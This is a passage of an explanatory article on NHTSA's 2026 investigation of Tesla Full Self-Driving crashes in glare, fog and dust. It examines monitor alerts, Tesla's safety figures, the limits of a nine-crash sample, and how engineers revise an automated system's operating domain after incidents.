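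In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter of July 2026, NHTSA asked about almost every step in monitoring. It asked how long the system takes to recognise that its view is obscured, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time remains before it disengages. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. For two versions of the monitor, it requested the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed exits from the domain. It also asked whether changes since April 2023 that reduced needless braking had caused more missed detections, the same trade-off as in the train example.

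### Tesla's account

According to Tesla's own analysis, the update to the monitor "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. An earlier alert might have given the driver time to brake, or might have changed the outcome only slightly. Even if the update had prevented all three crashes, the other six would still have happened. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

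On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also claimed a more fundamental solution, a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. The document that closed the preliminary evaluation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), refers to this call. NHTSA has since asked for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that use the capability. Even if the claim is correct, it concerns glare, and better processing cannot restore light that fog or dust has blocked.

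Tesla argues that FSD is safer than human driving. Its October 2026 safety report gives 6,006,200 miles per major collision with FSD engaged, about nine times the 660,164 miles for the average US driver, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). The FSD figure is only about three times the 2,031,221 miles for Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features on. No independent body has audited the figures. In June, before this report came out, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) told NHTSA of "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety data.

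On 21 November 2026, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD, which it says handles safety-critical cases 25 times better. It has not defined these cases or said what it compared. UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15*, citing Electrek, reports that the version also monitors drivers' attention less strictly in its faster driving profiles.

The latest official step appears to be the August 2026 extension recorded in NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). By early December there was no sign that Tesla had recalled cars over the problem or that NHTSA had closed the case. Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further deaths that November in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, but nothing published so far connects those crashes with poor visibility.

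### What nine crashes can show

The evidence about the monitor is the strongest. A single crash in glare without a timely alert proves that the monitor can fail in glare. Several such crashes, in conditions as common as glare, fog and dust, suggest a design weakness more than a freak event. The public documents don't show in how many of the nine crashes the monitor failed to detect the conditions and in how many it warned too late. The difference matters because the first fault calls for better sensing and the second for an earlier alert threshold.

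The crashes also raise doubts about the system's stated limits, mainly because Tesla's public statements included hardly any. NHTSA's letter quotes a post by Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these claims has no reason to take over in fog. NHTSA has asked for the system's maximum detection distance in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare, which could be used to set a speed limit. For example, if the cameras detected a stopped car at only 60 m in glare, and the car braked at 7 m/s² after one second, the stopping formula would give a maximum speed of about 82 km/h (51 mph).

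NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they were responsible for intervening. In 2024, Tesla made the "FSD Degraded" alert less conspicuous by changing it from red to yellow and removing the chime. NHTSA asked for any studies behind that decision. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as too many false alarms. Its drivers have to watch the road whether or not an alert sounds, but a supervisor who gets no signal until just before impact is a poor fallback, as the Tempe crash showed with a paid operator. It is also unclear in how many of the nine crashes an attentive driver could have seen the hazard through the same fog or glare.

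Nobody can calculate from nine crashes how risky FSD is in poor visibility, because the number of miles driven in those conditions is missing. NHTSA's July letter won't provide that number, since it asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model but not by visibility. The requested data also start in July 2024, after the fatal crash.

Tesla's overall average doesn't show how safe FSD is in poor visibility either. If 1% of FSD miles were in poor visibility and 10% of the major collisions happened there, Tesla's average of 6,006,200 miles per collision would combine about 6.6 million in good visibility with about 600,000 in poor visibility. The poor-visibility figure would be slightly worse than Tesla's figure for the average driver in all conditions. Human drivers also crash more in fog, so a fair comparison needs their rate in fog too.

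Even the count of nine is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. In a separate audit, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA noted numerous Tesla reports that arrived several months or more after the crash. The report of the fatal crash took seven months. The count also depends on the time window used. In its letter, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before impact, while Tesla uses five seconds in its safety report. If a driver took over in glare eight seconds before impact, the crash would appear only in NHTSA's count.

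Outsiders can check little of this. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the investigation were either blacked out or requests from Tesla for redaction.

### From an incident to a revised domain

After an incident, engineers have to establish what the conditions were, whether the written domain allowed them, what the monitor measured and what the driver could still do, in order to decide which part needs to change.

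| Finding | Change |
|---|---|
| The domain allowed the condition, but the detector failed | Tighten the limit, or improve the detector and test it again |
| The domain excluded the condition, but the monitor did not notice | Add a sensor or change the monitor's cut-off |
| The monitor noticed, but too late for the driver | Warn earlier, lower the speed or let the system brake |
| The domain did not mention the condition | Add a parameter and search older recordings for it |

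The second and third findings don't justify a tighter limit by themselves. If a railway already forbids automatic running below 150 m of visibility and the monitor fails to detect fog, raising the limit to 200 m doesn't improve the monitor's ability to detect it.

A single event can also lead engineers to restrict the wrong condition. After a near miss in low sun, a railway might ban automatic running for an hour after every sunrise, even though the cause was a scratched windscreen. Engineers should therefore try to reproduce the failure, first in a replay or simulation and then on a closed track, varying one condition at a time.

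Developers should test a changed monitor on ordinary journeys as well as on past incidents. Tesla's estimate that its change would have "affected" three of nine incidents comes only from the past incidents themselves, and a monitor that warned on every trip would have "affected" all nine. If a new cut-off caught six of the nine but also raised an alarm on 2% of ten million uneventful trips, drivers would receive 200,000 extra warnings.

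While this work goes on, the operator can restrict the domain at once, as Waymo did after the flood in San Antonio. The component's limits, the test plan, the driver's instructions and the monitor's settings should all change with it. The operator should also record which version each vehicle runs, so that it can later tell whether an incident happened before or after the correction.

If the revised system leaves its domain so often that it is of little use, Torens and colleagues suggest making the component more robust, adding a backup that performs nearly as well, or restricting operation to a smaller range in which exits are rare. For the regional train, the last option might mean running automatically only in summer. To restore automatic operation in winter, the maker would need recordings and staged encounters from winter for both the monitor and the detector.
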